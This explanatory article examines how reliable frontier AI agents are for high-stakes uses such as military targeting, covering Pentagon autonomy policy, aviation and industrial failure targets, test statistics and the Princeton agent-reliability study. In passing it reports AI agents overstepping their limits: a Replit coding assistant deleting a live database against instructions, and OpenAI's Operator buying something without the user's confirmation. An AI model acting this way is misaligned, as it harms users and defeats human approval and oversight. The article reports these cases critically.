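# How reliable frontier AI systems are for high-stakes action, in defence and other critical uses

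## What does reliability mean for an AI system that acts?

Reliability is the degree to which a system does its job the same way each time, keeps doing it when conditions vary, and fails in ways that people can foresee and survive. Engineers have long demanded it of aircraft and reactors. People began to demand it of AI models later, because for years most of them only sorted data or answered questions, and a wrong answer did no harm until somebody acted on it. Companies now sell models that run code, issue refunds and change records without a human operator, and armed forces are bringing them into the planning of attacks. Early in 2026 the subject became a public dispute when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

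A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with its software and tools. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, so that its output changes something in the world. For example, an airline's service agent looks up a booking, applies the fare rules and sends the refund. A high-stakes action is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause large, irreversible loss, such as setting a hospital infusion pump or firing a missile.

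### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can do it at least some of the time. Its reliability depends on how consistently, robustly and predictably it does the task, and on how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when the output is the final action.

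Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 900 right. If a clerk reads every draft and catches nine in ten errors, ten wrong refunds go out each day, and the clerk still has far less to write than before. Without the clerk, the same model would send out 100 wrong refunds a day.

It matters whether an agent's failures are predictable. If all 100 failures fell on tickets paid in two currencies, the airline could send those tickets to a person and let the agent handle the rest alone. An average score of 90% doesn't show whether the failures cluster in this way. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Does the system behave the same way on repeated runs? Does its performance decline only gradually when conditions change? Is its stated confidence lower when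 it is likely to fail? How severe is the damage when it does fail? A system with very modest abilities can do well on all four. A lift controller, for example, does very little, but it works dependably within its operating envelope, the conditions in which testers have shown that a system works and its owner allows it to act.

Anyone deploying an agent today is choosing among systems that fail, and the pattern of those failures can matter more than a few points of average score. This distinction would not matter for a system capable enough never to fail, because there would be no failures to predict.

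A model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could do the task, or how reliably. Developers train models to decline some requests, so a model that declines to plan an air strike might be able to plan one, well or badly. The absence of a test isn't evidence of poor performance either. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* uses Waymo, the robotaxi company, as a comparison. Waymo spent years collecting driving data, training on it and running evaluations under human oversight, and its cars still work only in carefully mapped places. Transformer argues that nobody has done the equivalent for general-purpose models on a battlefield, so nobody can say with confidence what they would get wrong there.

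### Words for failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used, as when a driving system trained only on dry roads has to cope with snow. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a small or irrelevant change. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a brittle agent handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Brittleness is harder to guard against by common sense, because no customer would expect the choice between those two phrases to matter, whereas snow would trouble a human driver too.

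In war, an opponent will try to make the system fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability under natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. An enemy who uses a decoy causes distribution shift on purpose, and will look for the change that does the most damage. A good score on a civilian reliability test therefore doesn't show how well the same system would perform against an enemy.

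Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as when a model gives 95% confidence for nearly all its right answers and 40% for nearly all its wrong ones. A model can easily have one without the other. For example, a model that is right seven times in ten and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Discrimination often matters more for a system that acts, because the natural safety rule (act above some level of confidence, ask a person below it) works only if most failures fall below that level.

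A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly, such as a civilian lorry marked as a missile launcher. When real targets are rare, most flags can be false positives even if the system's overall accuracy is high. If a detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers and the rest are civilian, and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles, it will flag about 100 of them and at most ten launchers. About nine in ten flags will therefore be wrong.

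An operator can always cut false positives by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more targets. The Department of Defense's glossary acknowledges this trade-off. It describes minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit, to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. A weapon that avoided unintended engagements by never firing would therefore not count as a success. The glossary does not specify what level is acceptable.

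### From advice to action

The same model error causes very different amounts of harm depending on where the model is used in the process that leads from a question to its consequence. For example, a hospital can use one model in four ways.

In the mildest case, the model only provides information. A doctor might ask which drugs interact badly with the ones her patient takes. If the answer is wrong, she can check it in a reference book before the patient takes anything. Mistakes still matter when people cannot easily check them. New York City ran a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, one of several incidents that Rabanser and colleagues collect.

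Next, the model recommends a dose of five milligrams. The doctor still decides, but she is now judging an answer she didn't come up with herself. The model can fail by proposing the wrong dose or by not showing her better options.

When the model acts with approval, it writes the order, and the order takes effect once a person approves it. The expected harm of an error is the harm it would cause times the chance that the person misses it. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, raises that chance. The approval step can also fail, as when OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation.

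Finally, the model sets the pump on its own. A failure then causes harm directly, and a flaw in the model is present in every pump that runs it. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and the deletion didn't need anyone's approval.

A common compromise between requiring approval and giving the system full independence is to let it act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Approval is known as "human in the loop" and watching as "human on the loop". How much protection the watcher provides depends on how long they have to step in. A nurse may have an hour to notice that a pump is running too fast, while a gunner may have two seconds to notice that the system has mistaken an airliner for a missile. The US military is considering a move towards this arrangement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI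 In Setting Military Targets* reports on a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The revision describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine's reference to AI initiating actions is about the future.

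### Language models and weapon software

Much public argument about AI weapons runs together two kinds of software that have little in common.

A large language model, the core of a frontier system, learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a sequence in an enormous body of text, and often images. One model can do many different tasks, such as summarising an intelligence report, writing code or drafting a plan, because each is a sequence to continue. The model is very large and normally runs in a data centre.

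A small vision model steers some drones through their last seconds of flight. Engineers train it on labelled pictures only to mark the objects in a camera frame and give each a label from a short fixed list, with a confidence score. It cannot follow a written order or weigh one report against another, but it can run many times a second on a cheap computer inside the drone. According to Transformer, drones of the kind flying in Ukraine often run such a model on board, on a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi computer, to make split-second judgements such as whether an object is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud. The Bumblebee, a drone that companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself once a human has chosen the target.

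Different kinds of AI software fail in different ways. A vision model can mistake a tractor for a tank or lose its target behind smoke. A language model can misread an order, invent a fact, or give different answers to the same question asked twice. So a drone that successfully homes in on a tank near Kharkiv is poor evidence that a language model could choose targets, and a chatbot that invents a court case is poor evidence that the drone will miss.

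The two can still be used in the same attack. US forces divide an attack on a moving or newly discovered target into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, target it (choose a weapon and get authority to use it), engage it, and assess the result. Software can do part of the work at every step, and a weapon's autonomy depends on which steps still need a person.

A vision model on a drone mostly tracks and engages targets. A frontier model is suited to an earlier stage, when someone has to sort thousands of reports and propose what to strike. OpenAI promised in its agreement with the Pentagon to keep its models in the cloud and off weapons, and has presented this separation as a safeguard. Transformer reports that Anthropic rejects the premise that separation is a safeguard, and itself concludes that a frontier model need not be inside a drone to help it kill autonomously.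 That seems right, because keeping the model off the drone limits what it can do in the final seconds before a strike but does not affect the quality of the target list.

### Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous", which in public debate usually means what the directive calls "autonomous".

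The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human chooses the specific target or group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that an operator sends against four particular tanks on a road is semi-autonomous, even if it navigates, times its attack and homes in without help. The same drone is autonomous if the operator sends it into a valley to destroy any tank of a given model it finds. On this reading, the Bumblebee is semi-autonomous because a human chooses its target.

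The directive can class a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervises it. Its "operator-supervised" sub-class covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves while an operator can step in and stop them. A ship's gun that an officer switches on against a salvo of incoming missiles would belong there. Transformer, which differs mainly in how it uses the word "autonomous", writes that no weapon in use today is fully autonomous, because people are still involved at some point between finding a target and striking it.

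The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It requires that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", sets testing requirements, and makes many autonomous designs subject to review by senior officials, with exemptions that include supervised defence against missile salvos. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. The 2023 revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this deletion but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to alter little.

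This wording does not bind other governments, and there is no internationally agreed definition, though *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that the 2012 American definition has been widely used in the debate. Even allies differ on what they require of the human, and a weapon could plausibly satisfy one requirement and fail another. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" and elsewhere "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility.

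For frontier models, the more awkward problem is scope, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It lists finding potential targets for operators and ranking those they have selected among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a language model that ranks targets on a screen at headquarters, far from any munition, is not obviously a weapon system. The definitions may soon change, or may already have changed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated the new text as forthcoming. CSIS also discusses treating the whole chain of software and decisions that leads to a strike as a weapon system,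 which would require a new definition. Under that definition, the model at headquarters could fall within the rules.

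## How reliable must a critical system be, and how is that proved?

Whatever the Pentagon's directive ends up covering, somebody has to decide how often a system may fail and what evidence would show that it stays within that limit. Regulators of aircraft and industrial plants set numerical limits decades ago. They also learned that nobody can check the strictest limits by running a system and counting its failures.

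### Targets in aviation and industry

In its guidance for certifying large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades a failure by its worst likely effect. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, and its average probability should be no higher than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for a hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for a major failure, which mainly makes the crew's job much harder. Rabanser and colleagues give the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but this limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft.

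The European version of the guidance explains where the billion comes from. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each one occurrence per billion flight hours. The target was thus based on an accident rate that the public already tolerated. AI systems that propose or choose military targets have no long public accident record, so it is hard to say what the equivalent limit would be.

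Refineries and chemical plants use a different scale. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two failure targets, one for systems that act only when needed and one for systems that work all the time. An emergency shut-off valve may sit idle for a year, so engineers use the chance that it fails when needed. For a controller that constantly keeps a burner within safe limits, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

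| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand (system needed once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (system needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

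Secondary accounts often mix up the two columns. For example, Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a probability below 1 in 100,000, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. That figure is the strict end of the per-demand range, but as an hourly limit it would be 1,000 times too lax. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly that many hours.

The unit makes a large difference for an AI agent. Suppose an agent fails dangerously on one task in 100. If people used it once a year, it would sit on the border between the two lowest levels. If it did one task an hour, its dangerous failure rate would be 1,000 times the loosest hourly figure in the table.

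How reliable a critical system must be depends on how much harm a failure does and how many chances it has to fail. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions makes about one mistake a century if it takes ten decisions a year, but ten a day if it takes 10,000 decisions a day. Ten mistakes a day may be tolerable if each one misfiles a form, while one a century may be too many if each one kills somebody. Companies sell the same frontier model for both kinds of work, so no single reliability score can show that the model is good enough.

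### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a system with failure rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n must be at least about 3/p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

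A system that passes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at one live firing a day. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,740. By the same arithmetic, showing a rate below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand test aircraft flying day and night.

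These numbers are minimums, because the rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand runs of one scenario mostly show how the system handles that scenario. Failures can also cluster, as when one out-of-date map misleads a system all afternoon, and 3,000 trials then give only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend that engineers analyse field failures with statistical models that allow for such clusters.

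Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, and count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a person. That seems right for safety, but testers also need to report the share of cases handed over, because a model that hands over half its cases could score nearly perfectly and still be of little use.

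### Why testing runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center studied this problem for flight software. They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the known shortcuts don't help. One shortcut is to fix each fault as testing exposes it and project the improving failure rate forward, but establishing such low rates this way still takes an impractical amount of testing.

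Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. This is attractive because testers could check each version's failure rate in about 300,000 hours. But the calculation requires independence, which Butler and Finelli saw no way to establish by experiment at such low rates. Earlier experiments had found that programmers who worked separately tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

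The same objection applies to having several copies of an AI model check each other. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Simply multiplying the agents' separate failure rates therefore doesn't give the chance that they all fail at once.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, concluded that other evidence, such as a careful development process, the record of similar products or a formal proof, could not support a claim of a failure rate anywhere near a billionth per hour. By their rule of thumb, someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about even odds of running for another 1,000. A claim about the next million hours, based on that evidence alone, would rest mostly on faith.

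Airliners have run on software for decades with a very good safety record, but that record was built up while they were carrying passengers. It doesn't contradict the two papers, which are about what anyone can show before a system enters service. A program may well be more reliable than its makers can prove at that stage.

Later work has avoided the limit only in special cases. In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby analysed a complex system backed up by a second one so simple that it may contain no faults. Under their assumptions, assessors can multiply the tested failure rate of the complex system by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. This method suits a small shutdown program that engineers can check against an exact specification. A frontier model cannot serve as the simple system, because nobody can write down the correct response to every instruction it might receive. It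 could perhaps be the complex system that such a program backs up.

Pan and colleagues propose accelerated testing, in which testers use the system more intensively, corrupt its inputs or make its surroundings harsher so that rare failures show up sooner. Makers of machine parts have long done this. They know roughly how much faster a part ages at a higher temperature, so they can convert a month in an oven into years of service. For language models, there is no established conversion between hostile test prompts and ordinary use. Accelerated tests are therefore good for finding an AI system's failures but poor for estimating how often they will happen.

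### Learned software in civil aircraft

Aviation regulators mostly avoid the problem by asking for rigour in proportion to the harm a software fault could do, instead of a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA and its European counterpart EASA accept, developers of the most critical software must trace the code back to requirements and show through testing that every condition in every decision affects the result. Regulators assume that this leaves very few dangerous faults, and experience has been consistent with that assumption.

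A neural network doesn't fit this scheme because its behaviour comes from numbers that training produced, and no engineer wrote any of them to meet a particular requirement. A tester can run every line of a network's code by giving it one picture and still learn almost nothing about how it will handle other pictures.

EASA has worked out a partial replacement. In its March 2024 guidance, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and estimate how well the model will perform on inputs it has not seen. The guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them, leaves more independent software for later, and assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*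 (2024), the FAA also separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications and expanding from there.

This approach could work for a small network with one job, such as finding the runway in a camera image. It is much harder to see what data would cover every order someone might give a general-purpose language model.

### How changes weaken old evidence

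Test results describe a system under the conditions in which it was tested, so Pan and colleagues treat a reliability claim as valid only for an exact configuration. If anyone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the set of documents the system searches, testers must record the change and retest whatever it may have affected. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. The technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed.

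With ordinary software, engineers can often tell which functions a change affects and retest only those. Retraining a neural network can shift all its parameters a little, so engineers can't easily tell which earlier test results still hold. On the strictest view, testers must start counting clean trials again from zero. If a company replaced its model every two months, testers would need about 50 clean trials a day to prove a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 before the next replacement.

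Testers also need to know when a system has changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the June order that called for a new version of the Pentagon's directive. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is probably aimed at suppliers who might restrict or disable their products, but it would also stop them from replacing a tested model unannounced.

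### Rare targets and false alarms

Moving a system to a new place can make its test results misleading, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It detects 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore produces 95 correct flags and 198 false alarms (2% of 9,900), so only about a third of its flags are correct.

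If the detector's maker had tested it on 5,000 military and 5,000 civilian objects, it would have produced 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 98% of its flags would have been right. A commander who read that figure and then used the detector over a town would find two in three flags wrong, even though the software had no new fault and the test report was accurate.

Commanders will usually send a detector where they expect to find the enemy, which raises the share of real targets among the objects it scans and makes its alerts much more reliable. The operating envelope should therefore include the expected share of real targets, along with the weather and the terrain.

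For 95% of the flags over the town to be right, the maker would have to cut false alarms from 2% of civilian objects to about one in 2,000. To show this by the rule of three, the maker would need to test the system on about 6,000 civilian objects from places like the town without a single false alarm.

### What the Pentagon requires

It is unclear whether the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 by its deadline of early September 2026. The defence secretary must by law notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but the notice need not be made public. The latest version known to be public took effect on 25 January 2023.

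In that version the Department of Defense gives no figure for how often a weapon may fail. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The standard of proof must fit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Aviation follows the same principle but sets numerical limits. One of the department's under secretaries is to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Officials may therefore have set some numerical thresholds, but they are not known to have published any.

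A single reliability threshold for all weapons would be a mistake, because a jammer and a missile differ so much in the harm they can do. Software is also difficult to assess. According to Military Standard 882E, the safety standard that the directive cites, engineers can rarely establish the probability that a software function will fail. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has over a hazard, and requires the most thorough analysis where it acts autonomously. These are fair reasons not to put one figure into a general directive, but they don't rule out publishing a threshold for each class of weapon. Unless the department does so, an outsider can't tell whether a weapon passed because it was reliable or because the threshold was low.

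Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through hardware and software checks, then realistic tests that include a search for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request instructions from its operator.

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they verify that there are plans for tests that can establish its reliability. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed its reliability and that someone will monitor changes in its use and surroundings. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the section on testing, so the tests appear to remain compulsory.

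A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes still call for tests to check that safety features have not deteriorated, and the department's test director can order further tests for each new "operating state". Engineers can list the operating states of a missile, such as armed, searching and homing, but there is no obvious list for a language model.

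Testers must also confirm that a weapon's algorithms can take in new data quickly, so that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. This is necessary when the enemy keeps inventing new decoys, but each correction makes some earlier test results out of date.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials apply all this. The department has disclosed little about how it uses the review process or which weapons have been through it (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

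### Who does the checking

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services that buy the weapons, does much of this work. Under the directive, the office develops standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, judges whether weapons under its oversight have met them, and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to about half that number: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He called the functions he was cutting redundant and non-essential. The office's duties under the directive did not change, and they are likely to grow as more weapons use AI.

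The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found other shortages. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on ten of the Defense Department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps to teach staff the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it received in 2023, and was unlikely to fill the rest. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a non-binding memo. Still, a project needs continuous monitoring to find out when its test results no longer apply.

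The presidential memorandum meanwhile orders the department and other agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, though it also requires standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. In a letter that June, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might increase the risk to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

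In a memo on counter-drone systems signed in September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If one part of the government has already cleared a system or accepted a test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same use of the same system unless a material change creates new risk.

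There is a good case for this, because a base can lose people to drones while it waits months for its defences, and repeating a test in identical conditions often adds little. But a system cleared at a desert outpost may face far more civilian aircraft near a city, and a retrained model may behave differently under the same product name. Officials will have to decide whether such differences are material before anyone has run the tests that would show it.

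## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured?

Most published tests of AI agents report one accuracy figure, the share of a fixed list of tasks that the agent completed, usually in a single run. This figure is a fair summary of capability, but measuring reliability requires more runs, some under changed conditions.

### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose two agents each average 80% on the same ten tasks. The first always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Running each task once would probably give them similar scores.

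Researchers can tell them apart by running each task several times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
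|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Which measure to use depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can run five drafts through an automatic check and keep one that passes should look at pass@5, and would prefer the erratic agent. An airline can't discard a wrong refund after sending it to a customer, so it should look at pass^5. Pan and colleagues want engineers to report all-of-k results, among other measures.

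A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or simply that it isn't very capable. A steady agent that solved only three tasks in ten would have a pass^5 of 0.30, close to the erratic agent's 0.33. To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Subtracting the variance from 1, as a share of this maximum, gives

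1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

and outcome consistency is the average of this over all tasks. A task counts as 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the result is a coin toss.

The measured value tends to be too high when there are few runs. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, mainly because it would solve a task five times in a row by luck about a third of the time.

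### The four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The rest of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that makes three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next may be right both times, but it is hard to budget for.

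Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, capped at 1

One measure of reliability is the proportion of its original success rate that an agent keeps when conditions change. It is calculated separately for tool failures, changes in data format and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that drops from 40% to 30%.

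Predictability depends on the confidence an agent states. To measure calibration, the researchers sort tasks into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on half its tasks and gets 70% of them right, and states 60% on the other half and gets 60% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 on the first half and zero on the second, so its calibration error is 0.10 and its score is 1 − 0.10, or 0.90.

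The discrimination score is based on every possible pair of one task the agent solved and one it failed. It is the share of those pairs in which the agent was more confident about the task it solved. An agent whose confidence was random would score about 0.5.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then in the version used here, where higher is better,

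Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 on that task if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Safety has a narrow meaning in this framework. It covers whether the agent broke its operating rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the breach could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

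Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate hard constraint, because the worst harm comes from rare events. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on an average.

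That is the right choice, though the severity scale has a similar weakness. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and the worst as 1, so deleting a database counts only four times as much as a minor violation. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require catastrophic failures to be 10,000 times rarer than major ones.

### The Princeton experiment

The final version of the study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

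The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated passenger, changes bookings and issues refunds, and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The study used 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had verified.

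The protocol specifies five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They note that turning off this randomness may overstate reliability, because some agents need it to reach their best accuracy.

They then changed the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Test software injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into a fifth of the agent's tool calls. In another set of runs, the data format changed, so that "14:00" became "2:00 PM" and database fields had new names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

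### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model development brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. On the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

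The dashboard also has a page for each model. The customer-service figures below come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Customer-service tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
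| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Attempts without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

**Consistency.** GPT-5.5's accuracy was 19 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its outcome consistency was only 0.03 higher. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled between the two models, from 33% to 63%, while outcome consistency went from 0.58 to 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 13% of the GAIA tasks but ties for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 agents, at 0.84, because it nearly always fails the same tasks. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more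 between runs.

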